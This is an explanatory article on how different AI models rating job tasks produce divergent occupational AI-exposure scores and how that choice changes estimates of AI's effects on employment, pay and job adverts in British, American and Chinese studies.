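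Rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 across tasks. Agreement on the scores themselves was moderate, with an average weighted kappa of 0.69. The authors compare this with a kappa of 0.36 for Gemini and Claude in Yin and colleagues' study. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the civil service kappa is weighted and so gives partial credit when models choose nearby scores on the eleven-step scale.

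The models' scores differed most on administrative and clerical duties in junior jobs, many of them in the courts service. About half the models scored these tasks near zero, and the other half scored them high. Their written explanations differed on whether the task needed a person to be present or to handle something physically. In the American study, scores for supervisory jobs differed for a similar reason.

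To test the effect of model age, the researchers had earlier versions of two of the models, Llama 3 70B from Meta and Nova Lite from Amazon, rescore 93,000 tasks from 10,000 adverts. The older versions scored tasks about 0.1 lower on average, a large difference when the average task scores 0.39. They also ranked the jobs differently. Llama's old and new job scores had a correlation of 0.54, and Nova's only 0.36. Two current models from separate companies agreed more closely, with a correlation of 0.68.

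This supports the British finding about Gemini that replacing a model with its successor can change the order of jobs at least as much as switching to another company's model. If someone updates a set of scores every year or two using a new version of the model, some occupations will appear to have become more exposed only because the model changed.

Human raters would not necessarily be more consistent than models. Fifteen specialists in AI tools for the civil service scored 71 of the tasks with the same rubric. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was 0.36 for the specialists, compared with 0.67 for the eight models on the full set of tasks.

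### Levels move more than ranks

Henseke and colleagues changed the threshold instead of the model and also found that the scores shifted a lot while the ranking of jobs changed little. Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% of the time cut the share of highly exposed jobs (those scoring above 0.5) from 29% to 4%, but the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.9.

Changing the list of tasks has a similar effect. The researchers repeated their procedure on an OECD survey of adult skills, which uses different questions about work. Average exposure in the OECD data was 0.49, higher than the average from any of the nine models on the British survey. But the two surveys' scores had a correlation of 0.94 across broad combinations of occupation and industry.

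Ranks have not always been stable, though. In *Large Language Models at Work in China's Labor Market* (2023), GPT-4 and two Chinese models, GLM and InternLM, rated Chinese occupations. Across detailed occupations, the correlations between their ratings were only 0.19 to 0.29. Grouping the occupations into 63 broader categories raised the correlations to between 0.31 and 0.59, probably because errors on individual occupations partly cancel out within a group.

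Later models have agreed more closely. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of 750 million Chinese job adverts, used fourteen models and reports a single-model reliability of 0.81 for exposure to language models. The table below compares four of the experiments. The last column shows the ratio of the highest average score to the lowest, which is 3.6 for Yin and colleagues' study.

| Experiment | Raters | Items compared | Correlation between raters | Highest average ÷ lowest |
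|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Large Language Models at Work in China's Labor Market* | 3 | 63 occupation groups | 0.31 to 0.59 | 2.9 |
| *Nine Raters, One Index* | 9 | 1,100 activity-occupation pairs | 0.74 to 0.92 | 1.6 |
| Espinal Maya | 3 | 114 tasks | 0.31 to 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink | 3 | 894 occupations | about 0.97 | 1.1 |

The correlations are not strictly comparable, because averages over whole occupations almost always agree more closely than ratings of single tasks. The last three experiments also asked for graded scores or probabilities instead of one of three labels, which may help explain why the models' averages are closer together than in Yin and colleagues' study. The averages still differ enough to change any count of highly exposed jobs.

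### Desk work and manual work

The contrast between office work and manual work can inflate these correlations, as it probably did for the original four models. The clearest evidence comes from Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index of how easily AI could learn each task through reinforcement learning (trial and error). Every task that needs a physical body scores zero. Only the other tasks are scored on the eight separate features, such as whether a computer can check the result.

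The main rater, Gemini 3.8 Flash, put 44% of 17,893 tasks in the physical category. GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 rated the same tasks, and each agreed closely with Gemini at the level of occupations. Correlations across individual tasks were lower, between 0.87 and 0.90, and pairs of models agreed on whether a task was physical about 94% to 95% of the time.

The zeros alone can produce much of that agreement. Suppose two raters both give zero to the same 44% of tasks. Each rater's scores for the remaining tasks average 52 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 15, but the two sets of scores are uncorrelated. The correlation across all tasks would still be about 0.84, because the gap between 0 and 52 is much larger than the differences among the nonzero scores.

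The real correlations are somewhat higher than 0.84, even though the models disagreed about whether some tasks were physical. So the models probably agreed about desk tasks too, but the 0.97 correlation for occupations overstates how closely they agreed.

Dropping the physical tasks had a dramatic effect when Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared their index with the 2023 scores:

| 2023 score | Correlation, all tasks | Correlation, without physical tasks |
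|---|---|---|
| Alpha, rated by GPT-4 | 0.576 | 0.549 |
| Beta, rated by GPT-4 | 0.912 | 0.379 |
| Zeta, rated by GPT-4 | 0.888 | 0.005 |
| Beta, rated by people | 0.854 | −0.102 |

With all tasks included, the new index looks almost interchangeable with the beta score. Without the physical tasks, their correlation is weak, and the correlation with the human-rated beta disappears. Zeta's correlation probably drops so far because zeta gives full credit to both E1 and E2, so most desk tasks, which have one of those labels, get the same score. Alpha separates the desk tasks that a chatbot alone could speed up from the others, and its correlation hardly changes.

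These figures compare measures of two different things, how much time AI saves and how easily AI could learn the task, so the drop doesn't measure disagreement between raters. It does show that a correlation above 0.9 can reveal little about the order of office jobs. For example, chief executives and musicians have high beta scores but score low on the new index, while the reverse is true of power plant operators and railway conductors.

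Other experiments had similar results. Ledingham and colleagues compared two current models' scores for civil service jobs, much of which is desk work, and found a correlation of only 0.68. In the British survey, all nine models put the two more skilled groups of occupations far above the two less skilled ones. But two models disagreed with the other seven about the order of the top two groups, one made up of higher managers and professionals and the other of lower managers and clerical staff. The fourteen models in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* were most consistent when rating manual skill (reliability of 0.92) and least consistent when rating how well a task combines human and AI work (0.57).

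Rankings are therefore a good guide to whether accountants are more exposed than roofers, but a much weaker one for comparing accountants with lawyers, particularly if the rankings come from a single model.

### A new rubric for 2026

In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, released in November 2026, Luca Mouchel and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) rewrote the rubric for current technology. The rater now imagines an AI agent that can browse the web, fill in forms, and work in the user's email, spreadsheets and documents. The 50% threshold and the labels stayed the same. Seven models rated 18,796 O\*NET tasks. All seven have downloadable weights and can run on one graphics processor, so other researchers can repeat the ratings exactly, even if companies change their hosted models. Mouchel and colleagues acknowledge that smaller models may underestimate what the most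 capable systems can do.

The models' average scores ranged from 0.205 to 0.369, a factor of 1.8. Alibaba's Qwen3 had the lowest average, and the other six models averaged at least 0.288. The spread is about half that in Yin and colleagues' study, even though the raters again had to choose between labels. The half-weight for tool-dependent tasks may account for some of the difference, since it reduces how much disagreements between E1 and E2 affect the scores.

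The prompt mattered almost as much as the choice of model. Mouchel and colleagues ran every model twice, once with the rubric and a job description, and once with extra context. This included recent news and research about AI, survey data on working conditions, and an instruction to split each task into steps and base the label on the steps that take the most time. The extra context lowered the average score from 0.465 to 0.311, and the share of American workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 from 53% to 30%. The researchers added all the context at once, so we can't tell which part lowered the scores.

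The authors compared their results with GPT-4's ratings from 2023. Most of the difference came from tool-dependent tasks. GPT-4 had put 41% of tasks in that category, while the new models, with the extra context, put only 12% to 24% there. Six of the seven also labelled more tasks E1 than GPT-4 had. The comparison therefore depends on how much weight tool-dependent tasks receive:

| Weight on tool-dependent tasks | Workers in occupations above 0.5, GPT-4's 2023 ratings | Same, average of the seven models with context |
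|---|---|---|
| 0 (as in alpha) | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| 0.5 (as in beta) | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| 1 (as in zeta) | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

The number of highly exposed workers more than doubles between the two sets of ratings if these tasks get no weight, and falls by a third if they get full weight. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no evidence about AI can settle which weight is right, because the choice depends on how much a score should count software that nobody has built yet.

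Ranks were again more stable. A version of the new index that weights the models to match recorded use of Claude had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the 2023 scores. Some occupations still moved a long way, with court reporters falling from 0.96 to 0.21 and paralegals rising from 0.53 to 0.86. When the researchers counted only E1 tasks, the rank correlation dropped to 0.54, so the ranking's stability also depends on the formula.

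### Whether newer models give higher scores because they know more

If newer models give higher scores because they know more about AI, some of the disagreement is good news. GPT-5's scores are about double GPT-4's, which fits this explanation, but Gemini 2.5 is also newer than GPT-4 and its scores are low. The later experiments allow a better test because several compare successive versions from the same company.

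| Comparison | Average exposure, oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, in *Nine Raters, One Index* | 0.40, 0.38, 0.29 |
| OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Luna, in *Nine Raters, One Index* | 0.35, rising to 0.46, then back to 0.35 |
| Older and current versions of Llama and Nova, in Ledingham and colleagues | Current versions about 0.1 higher |

If knowledge of AI's progress were the main influence, all three rows would rise, but only the civil service row does. Google's averages fell with each generation, and the newest Gemini had the lowest average of all nine models. OpenAI's averages rose and then returned to where they began.

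Differences between the questions may explain part of this. Ledingham and colleagues asked what current AI systems could do. A model's answer to that depends on when its training data ends, so an older model would describe older technology. Henseke and colleagues asked what language models add beyond the tools workers already have, and allowed for software that does not exist yet. A 2024 model's answers could already take such software into account, so later progress had less room to raise the scores.

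The results from MIT suggest another reason. As chatbots gain abilities that once needed separate software, some tasks should move from E2 to E1. This raises alpha by the full amount but beta by only half, and beta may not rise at all if stricter judgements about imagined software move other tasks out of E2. If Yin and colleagues used alpha, as their figures suggest, the doubling between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may reflect real progress that a beta-like score would mostly miss. The evidence for this is indirect, because the MIT researchers changed the rubric, the models and the prompt at the same time.

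So new knowledge probably raises some scores, especially for direct exposure, but it cannot explain most of the disagreement. It does not explain why Gemini's scores fell, or why Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 differ so much. The Financial Times suggests that newer models' ratings may reflect future use of AI, so scores from 2026 could match how people use it in 2028. Even then, we would not know which of two conflicting models from the same year is right.

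Henseke and colleagues also tested a related worry that Yin and her co-authors had raised, that newer models give higher scores to work early adopters already do with AI. They compared pairs of versions from the same company to see whether the later one had raised its ratings most for activities that people often use Claude for. They found no significant shift in five of the six pairs. They did find one between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though Gemini's average score fell. The later model may have learned from reports of how people use AI, or it may simply have rated the work more accurately, and the test cannot distinguish between the two.

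## How the choice of AI model changes employment estimates

AI models agree more about which jobs are most exposed than about how exposed those jobs are. Whether that agreement is enough for a study of employment depends on how researchers use the scores in their calculations and which other differences between jobs they control for.

### From a score to a coefficient

Economists usually make a difference-in-differences comparison with a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. With exposure scores, this takes four steps:

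1. Give every worker in the data the exposure score of their occupation.
2. Mark each record as before or after the chosen date. The marker, "Post", is 0 before the date and 1 after it.
3. Multiply the score by the marker.
4. Estimate how the outcome, such as whether the person has a job, varies with the product.

The equation is:

outcome = β × (exposure × Post) + occupation effect + year effect + controls + error

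The occupation effects absorb permanent differences between occupations, and the year effects absorb anything that affects all occupations equally. The controls are characteristics such as age and education. The coefficient β is how much more the outcome changed in an occupation with a score of 1 than in one with a score of 0. If β is −2 percentage points, employment in an occupation scoring 0.6 fell by 0.8 percentage points relative to one scoring 0.2.

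If a rater adds 0.3 to every score, β stays the same, because the year effects absorb the addition. If a rater doubles every score, β and its standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the estimate, both halve. Researchers usually call an estimate statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. A change of scale therefore cannot change an estimate's sign or make it lose significance.

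The calculation also gives each occupation one fixed score, although AI improved greatly after 2022. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) describes an alternative by Dominski and Lee, who asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 to rate tasks at five stages of technological progress. Exposure in occupations such as customer service rose from about 50% with early language models to over 80% with later ones. If exposure rises by different amounts in other occupations, fixed scores will misplace some occupations relative to others for part of the period.

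### Results for workers and counties

Yin and colleagues ran these regressions separately with each AI model's scores. Across individual workers, the size of the coefficient differed by a factor of 2.4 between models. Across counties, the estimate was negative and statistically significant with one model's scores, but positive and insignificant with another's.

The Financial Times reports that GPT-4's original scores gave a weak negative effect on employment and Gemini's gave a weak positive one. This probably refers to the county estimates, the only ones Yin and her co-authors describe as changing sign. GPT-4 is the least comparable of the four raters.

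The county evidence for job losses disappears when the rater changes, which is a serious problem for anyone who relied on the negative estimate. Some accounts overstate this result. Yin wrote in IZA World of Labor that the conclusions "reversed" and that one model's scores predicted employment gains, but that model's positive estimate was statistically insignificant, which isn't evidence of gains. For example, an estimate of +0.05 with a standard error of 0.10 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.15 to +0.25, so the data are compatible with a loss, a gain or no effect.

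### How much of the difference is scale

The worker-level coefficients differ 2.4-fold, which may be because the raters ordered or spaced the occupations differently, or because some used a wider range of scores than others. The range matters if the researchers did not standardise the scores.

The 3.6-fold difference in average exposure doesn't show whether scale explains the 2.4-fold difference in employment coefficients, because a coefficient depends on how much the scores vary, not on their average. In later regressions, Ogut and Yin standardised the same four models' scores and used them with a large American survey. All four employment coefficients were negative, and the largest was only 1.3 times the smallest. This suggests that differences in scale could account for much of the 2.4-fold difference if the original regressions used unstandardised scores, but the two sets of regressions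 are not identical, so the comparison can't prove it.

Researchers can remove the ambiguity by using each rater's own scores to report the effect of moving from a typical low-exposure occupation to a typical high-exposure one. If two raters' results still differ, the raters disagree about which jobs are exposed.

### Why the county estimates can change sign

Differences in the scale the raters used cannot explain the county result, because they cannot change the sign of an estimate. The raters must have differed on which counties are more exposed, or by how much. This can happen even if they disagree about only one kind of job.

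In a county-level study, each county typically gets the average score of its jobs, with more weight on jobs that employ more people. Suppose that two raters both score office jobs 0.8 and manual jobs 0.1, but one scores supervisors 0.2 and the other 0.7:

| | County A | County B |
|---|---|---|
| Office jobs | 30% | 25% |
| Supervisors | 10% | 20% |
| Manual jobs | 60% | 55% |
| Exposure if supervisors score 0.2 | 0.320 | 0.295 |
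| Exposure if supervisors score 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.395 |

Suppose one AI model rates County A as more exposed than County B, and another model rates County B as more exposed. If employment then grows faster in County A, exposure will appear to go with faster job growth under the first model's scores and with slower job growth under the second's. Average exposure scores differ much less between counties than between occupations, so a disagreement about one common job can matter more when comparing counties.

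A significant estimate and an insignificant one do not necessarily differ significantly from each other. Suppose the two county estimates are −0.20 and +0.05, each with a standard error of 0.10. The standard error of the difference is:

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two estimates, or how closely they would move together if the researchers repeated the study with new samples. If the estimates came from unrelated data, ρ would be 0 and the standard error of the difference would be 0.14. The gap of 0.25 would then be 1.8 standard errors, just short of significance. But both estimates use the same counties and employment figures, so they share most of their random variation. With ρ at 0.9, the standard error falls to 0.045 and the gap is 5.6 standard errors.

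A test of the difference between the two estimates therefore has to account for the shared data, for example by redrawing the sample of counties many times and recalculating both estimates each time. In their abstract, Yin and colleagues report the sign and significance of the county estimates but no test of the difference. Even a clear difference would show only that the choice of rater matters, not which rater is right.

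### Errors that follow the type of job

Yin and her co-authors describe the raters' mistakes as non-classical measurement error. A short derivation shows why this is worse than random error. Let E be an occupation's true exposure, and let employment change by βE + ε, where ε stands for all other influences and is unrelated to E. The researcher has only a score M = E + u, where u is the rater's error. The estimated coefficient is the covariance of the score with the employment change, divided by the variance of the score:

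estimate = [β Var(E) + β Cov(E, u) + Cov(u, ε)] / Var(M)

If the errors are random, both covariances are zero and the estimate is β × Var(E) / (Var(E) + Var(u)). With a variance of 0.04 for true exposure and 0.01 for the error, the estimate is 0.8β. Random error therefore shrinks the estimate towards zero without changing its sign.

If the errors are related to true exposure, Cov(E, u) is no longer zero. Yin and Ogut analyse this case for chat-log measures, but their formula fits any score of the form λE plus unrelated noise. The estimate is βλκ / (λ²κ + 1), where κ is the variance of true exposure divided by the variance of the noise. With κ at 4, the estimate is 0.8β if λ is 1, and 0.47β if λ is 2. If λ is 0.5, a poor score gives exactly β by accident, because the narrower scale doubles the coefficient and the noise halves it. The estimate has the same sign as β as long as λ is positive.

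The estimated effect can change sign if the errors are correlated with the other influences on employment, so that Cov(u, ε) is not zero. In the invented example below, each unit of true exposure reduces employment by 10%, and supervisory jobs grow by 8% for reasons unrelated to AI.

| Occupation | Employment change | Accurate score | Random error | Supervisors overrated | Supervisors underrated |
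|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | −6% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Office managers | +2% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Labourers | −2% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Site supervisors | +6% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| **Estimated coefficient** | | **−10** | **−8** | **+3.2** | **−16** |

Random error reduces the estimated harm from 10 to 8. Overrating supervisors makes the harm look like a benefit, because the rater gives high scores to jobs that happened to be growing. Underrating them exaggerates the harm. Controlling for supervisory jobs would restore the correct estimate of −10 in both cases, but the researcher would have to know that the rater had misjudged them.

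The accurate scores and the scores that overrate supervisors have a correlation of 0.8 but give coefficients with opposite signs. This can happen even with a correlation of 0.9, which is about what Ogut and Yin found between the four models. One score can then have a correlation as strong as −0.22 with employment growth while the other has a correlation of +0.22. When exposure explains only a small part of the change in employment, raters can agree closely and still produce estimates with opposite signs.

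The direction of the bias depends on which jobs a model scores wrongly and on how employment in those jobs changed for other reasons. The example does not reproduce the county result, in which Gemini's scores produced the positive estimate even though Gemini gave supervisors low scores.

### British pay

In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke and colleagues ran two employment studies nine times each, once with each model's scores. They used each occupation's exposure rank instead of its score, which removes differences in how high the models score overall. Their coefficients compare an occupation about three-quarters of the way up the ranking with one about a quarter of the way up.

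The pay study covers 279,709 employees in 89 occupation groups in the UK's Labour Force Survey, from 2017 to early 2026. The outcome is the logarithm of hourly pay, with controls for age, sex, education and country of birth. From 2023 onward, pay in the more exposed occupations was about 2% lower relative to pay in the less exposed ones than in 2022. The estimate was negative and significant for all nine raters, ranging only from −1.8% to about −2.2%.

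The result is robust to the choice of rater, but this doesn't show that AI caused it. The table shows the yearly estimates based on one rater's scores. A positive figure means that the pay advantage of more exposed occupations was larger than in 2022.

| Year | Difference from 2022 (log points) |
|---|---|
| 2017 | +0.031 |
| 2018 | +0.033 |
| 2019 | +0.023 |
| 2020 | +0.022 |
| 2021 | −0.001 |
| 2023 | +0.003 |
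| 2024 | −0.017 |
| 2025 | −0.037 |
| Early 2026 | −0.046 |

The pay advantage shrank by about 3% between 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, then held steady until 2023 and began to shrink again in 2024. The delay fits the gradual spread of AI better than a sudden effect of ChatGPT's release. But the first decline happened without generative AI, and whatever caused it could have returned. The two groups were not on parallel trends, so the method cannot separate the effect of AI from the earlier decline.

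### British job adverts and remote work

The study of job adverts is more sensitive to the choice of rater. Henseke and colleagues used official counts of online adverts by occupation, local area and quarter. They compared occupations within the same broad group, such as professionals, and allowed each region its own path over time. After ChatGPT's release, the number of new adverts fell by about 14% in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. The estimates were again negative and significant with all nine raters.

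These trends also started before ChatGPT's release. From 2017 to 2019, more exposed occupations had relatively more new adverts than they did just before the release, but that advantage had disappeared by the third quarter of 2020.

Remote work could instead explain the fall in job adverts, as it had a correlation of 0.82 with exposure across these occupations. The researchers measured remote work as the share of an occupation's full-time staff who mainly worked from home in 2021–22, and allowed its relationship with job adverts to change over time. They could then test whether exposed occupations fared worse than others with a similar amount of remote work.

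With this control, the negative result disappeared. The estimates were positive and significant for seven raters, ranging from 0.088 to 0.167 log points, or roughly 9% to 18% more adverts. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, they were slightly negative (−0.015 and −0.008) and not significant. Someone using a single model could have concluded either that exposed occupations gained adverts or that nothing had happened, depending on the model.

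Controlling for remote work makes the choice of rater matter more because it removes much of what the raters agree on. All raters put office jobs above manual ones, and remote work separates those jobs too. The differences that remain are mostly between jobs with similar amounts of remote work, and the models agree less on how to order those. For example, if two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and each has a correlation of 0.82 with remote work, holding remote work constant lowers the correlation between the raters to about 0.69.

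### Pooling nine estimates

Henseke and colleagues combined the nine estimates with a formula that the statistician Donald Rubin developed for missing data. The pooled coefficient is the average of the nine. Its variance has two parts:

total variance = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

W is the average of the squared standard errors, and represents the uncertainty that would remain if all the raters agreed. B is the variance of the coefficients across the m raters. If all nine raters gave the same coefficient, B would be zero and the pooled standard error would be no larger than usual. The published estimates for pay and new adverts give these results:

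| | Pay | New adverts | New adverts, with remote-work control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average coefficient | −0.020 | −0.147 | +0.094 |
| W | 0.00005 | 0.00007 | 0.00009 |
| B | 0.000002 | 0.0008 | 0.0042 |
| Pooled standard error | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.069 |
| Share of variance from raters | 5% | 92% | 98% |

The pooled estimate in the last column is positive but only 1.4 standard errors from zero, so it is not statistically significant, even though the estimates from seven of the nine raters are. Averaging the nine standard errors would have given about 0.009, which would not have reflected the disagreement between raters at all.

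The designs of the two studies help explain the contrast. The pay study compares all occupations with one another, including office jobs with manual ones, while the advert study compares occupations only within broad groups. The raters' disagreements therefore affect the results of the advert study even before it controls for remote work.

The standard errors for adverts may also be too small. The researchers treated the same occupation in different local areas as separate clusters, although it has the same exposure score everywhere. Clustering by occupation, as they did for pay, would probably increase them. Fewer of the seven positive estimates might then be significant, and the raters would account for a smaller share of the total variance. The coefficients would still range from slightly negative to clearly positive.

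Henseke and colleagues describe their use of Rubin's formula as heuristic because they chose the nine models deliberately rather than sampling them at random from all possible raters. The pooled interval also does not account for errors that all nine models share. They therefore recommend reporting every rater's estimate alongside the pooled one.

### The Stanford payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses US payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for firms with over 26 million workers. The August 2026 version follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. The researchers sorted occupations into fifths by the beta scores GPT-4 gave them.

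Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% after November 2022 in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in the data up to July 2025. It came mainly from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving their jobs. More experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the authors found no widespread job losses across the whole workforce.

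Sorting occupations into fifths uses only their ranks, so the large differences in average exposure between GPT-4, Gemini and Claude do not by themselves undermine this result.

Changes in rank could still affect the employment estimate, but only if they move an occupation across the line between the top two fifths and the rest. If two raters' scores follow a bell curve, about 14% of occupations would switch sides at a correlation of 0.9, and about 20% at 0.8. If 14% switched, the shortfall would drop from 19% to about 14%, assuming that all occupations had the same number of young workers and that those that switched had grown at the average rate of the group they left. Unless a few very large occupations switched, the real change would probably be smaller, because occupations near the line are likely to have growth closer to the overall average.

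That calculation assumes that occupations switch exposure groups at random. The result could change much more if a new rater mainly moved the occupations where young people's employment had fallen most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap persists with other exposure measures, including the older AIOE scores based on human abilities. This test is demanding in one respect, because those measures use different methods as well as different raters. But a direct test of the problem that Yin and colleagues found would sort the same payroll records by GPT-5's, Gemini's and Claude's ratings under the 2023 rubric.

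Rater error alone also can't easily explain the difference between age groups. Scores are assigned by occupation, so young and experienced accountants have the same score. If GPT-4 had overrated jobs that were shrinking for some other reason, employment should usually have fallen among experienced workers in those jobs too. Rater error could produce the pattern only if GPT-4 tended to overrate occupations where something other than AI was hurting young workers in particular.

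### Remote work and earlier trends in the American data

Remote work could have had that effect, for instance if firms are less willing to hire beginners they cannot train in person. According to the Financial Times, Lambert and Schindler think they found a larger role for remote work than other studies did partly because they measured it using job adverts that offer remote or hybrid work. Other researchers had used judgements about which jobs people could do from home.

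Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since used both Lambert and Schindler's data and the older kind of measure, and report that the gap for young workers broadly remains. The two teams therefore still disagree, and their different measures of remote work no longer fully explain why.

The Stanford estimates shrink when the researchers control for the education levels of occupations. This could mean that something other than AI hurt young graduates. It could also mean that the control removes part of AI's real effect, since AI may replace the kind of knowledge people learn in formal education. The regression can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

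More and less exposed occupations were also on different paths before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. These differences can determine a study's result. Ogut and Yin's negative estimate, which combines several measures, becomes slightly positive and insignificant when they leave out 2020 and 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later decline took them below that position and did not just reverse a temporary boom. The gap also kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work.

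These points make a purely pandemic-related explanation less likely, but the authors still present their findings as descriptive, not as an estimate of AI's effect. The gap is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. The sample overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed occupations.

Changing the AI model that rates the jobs would be most informative in the remote-work check. In the British data, the scores from all nine models showed a fall in job adverts before the researchers controlled for remote work. Afterwards, some showed a fall and others a rise. Repeating the Stanford remote-work check with several models' scores would show whether the gap for young workers still appears whichever model is used.

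## Combining several models' scores into one

A researcher with several conflicting sets of scores can run the same study once with each set and pool the results, as Henseke and colleagues did in Britain. Ogut and Yin instead developed a method that combines the scores within a single analysis, and applied it to the ratings by GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5.

### Several readings of one hidden quantity

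The method assumes that every occupation has a true but unobservable level of exposure, and that each score is an imperfect measurement of it. The scores are like readings from several thermometers in one room, where one may always read too high, another may move two degrees for every real degree, and all of them fluctuate a little at random. If they all rise together, the room is probably getting warmer, but a rise in only one is probably an error in that thermometer.

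In symbols, the score from source s is:

M_s = μ_s(E) + U_s

E is the hidden exposure, U_s is the source's random error, and μ_s is the rule by which the source turns exposure into a score. The rule can be a curve, as long as higher exposure always gives a higher score and the curve is smooth. Near the average occupation, it is approximately:

μ_s(E) ≈ a_s + c_s × E + ½ × γ_s × E²

Here a_s is how high or low the source scores overall, c_s is how strongly its scores respond to exposure, and γ_s is how much the line bends. If γ_s is negative, the scores flatten towards the top, so the source might score clerks well above roofers but give clerks and lawyers almost the same score.

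Ogut and Yin found a curved relationship between each of the four models' scores and the other models' scores. Claude's and GPT-4's scores flatten towards the top, while GPT-5's and Gemini's spread out there. Claude labels most tool-dependent tasks E1, which pushes many office jobs close to the maximum score and could explain why its scores flatten.

### How the estimator works

The calculation has three steps:

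1. Divide the sources into two groups and average the standardised scores within each group.
2. Calculate three covariances: employment with the first average, employment with the second average, and the two averages with each other.
3. Combine them as follows:

estimate = ± √(σ_Y1 × σ_Y2 / σ_12)

σ_Y1 and σ_Y2 are the covariances with employment, and σ_12 is the covariance between the averages. The estimate takes the sign of the covariances with employment.

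To see why this works, suppose the rules are straight lines with slopes c₁ and c₂, the hidden exposure has a variance of 1, and its true effect on employment is β. Then σ_Y1 is βc₁, σ_Y2 is βc₂ and σ_12 is c₁c₂, so the slopes cancel in σ_Y1σ_Y2/σ_12 and leave β². The random errors also drop out if each group's errors are unrelated to the other's and to employment.

In the invented example below, the true effect is −2 and the covariance between the two averages is 0.4.

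| | Covariance with employment | Variance | Ordinary regression estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First average | −1.6 | 1.0 | −1.6 |
| Second average | −1.0 | 0.4 | −2.5 |

The first average alone understates the effect because 36% of its variance is noise. The second alone overstates it because its narrow scale inflates the coefficient more than the noise shrinks it. The combined formula gives −√(1.6 × 1.0 / 0.4), which is exactly −2.

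If the rules are curves, the cancellation isn't exact. Ogut and Yin therefore report a range around the estimate, and calculate its half-width as a proportion of the estimate:

Δ = B² × (κ₄ − 1 − κ₃²) / 8

B is the largest bend of any source, measured relative to that source's slope. κ₃ is the skewness, or lopsidedness, of the exposure distribution, and κ₄ is its kurtosis, which is high if there are many extreme values. The researchers need at least four sources to estimate B, because they compare each source with two separate groups of the others.

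### Deciding which scores belong together

The researchers started with six scores: one from each of the four AI models, the older AIOE score based on human abilities, and Webb's patent-based score. Across 682 occupations, correlations between pairs of AI models ranged from 0.88 (Claude and Gemini) to 0.93 (GPT-5 and Gemini). The AIOE's correlations with the four models ranged from 0.82 to 0.88. Webb's score barely correlated with any of the others (0.03 to 0.10).

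Before looking at employment, Ogut and Yin tested whether each score shared a common factor with the rest. Webb's scores did not, so Ogut and Yin excluded them from the combination and treated them as a measure of something else. Setting the rule in advance prevents researchers from dropping a score because they dislike its employment result. But the rule would also exclude a score that disagreed with the others because it was more accurate.

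### The employment estimates

The employment data come from the American Community Survey, an annual household survey by the US Census Bureau. They contain 8.88 million worker-year records from 2015 to 2024, covering 379 occupations. The coefficients below are in percentage points of employment per standard deviation of exposure.

| Score | Change in employment after 2022 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
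| GPT-5 | −0.197 | 0.084 |
| Gemini 2.5 | −0.206 | 0.082 |
| AIOE | −0.223 | 0.090 |
| GPT-4 | −0.258 | 0.087 |
| Claude 4.5 | −0.262 | 0.095 |
| Webb's patent score | +0.023 | 0.092 |
| **Four AI models combined** | **−0.264** | **0.088** |
| **Four AI models and AIOE combined** | **−0.239** | **0.090** |

The four-model estimate is slightly larger than any single model's because the combined formula corrects for random error, which shrinks each single-model estimate towards zero.

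Ogut and Yin say the six single-score estimates differ by a factor of eleven, which is 0.262 divided by 0.023. That ratio means little because the smaller number comes from Webb's estimate, which is close to zero and has the opposite sign from the other five. If Webb's estimate had been +0.001, the factor would have been 262. Among the other five scores, the largest estimate is 1.3 times the smallest.

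For the five-score combination, the curves add only 1.23% uncertainty, giving a range of −0.242 to −0.236. The ordinary 95% confidence interval, which reflects the limited sample, runs from −0.417 to −0.062 and is about sixty times as wide. The curves are therefore a minor problem for this regression once several similar scores are available.

The combined estimate depends much more on which years are included than on which AI model is used. Without 2020 and 2021, it changes from −0.239 to +0.042, with a standard error of 0.114. This 0.28-percentage-point shift is more than four times the gap between the highest and lowest estimates from the four AI models. More exposed occupations had unusually high relative employment in those two years, when professional work moved online during the pandemic, so a return to normal afterward looks like a loss. When the researchers pretended that the change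 had happened in 2019 and used only data from before 2023, they still found a significant "effect", this time positive.

Ogut and Yin present the estimates as a test of their method and do not claim that AI reduced employment. Combining the models' scores addresses errors in those scores, but it does not correct for trends that already differed between exposed and unexposed occupations.

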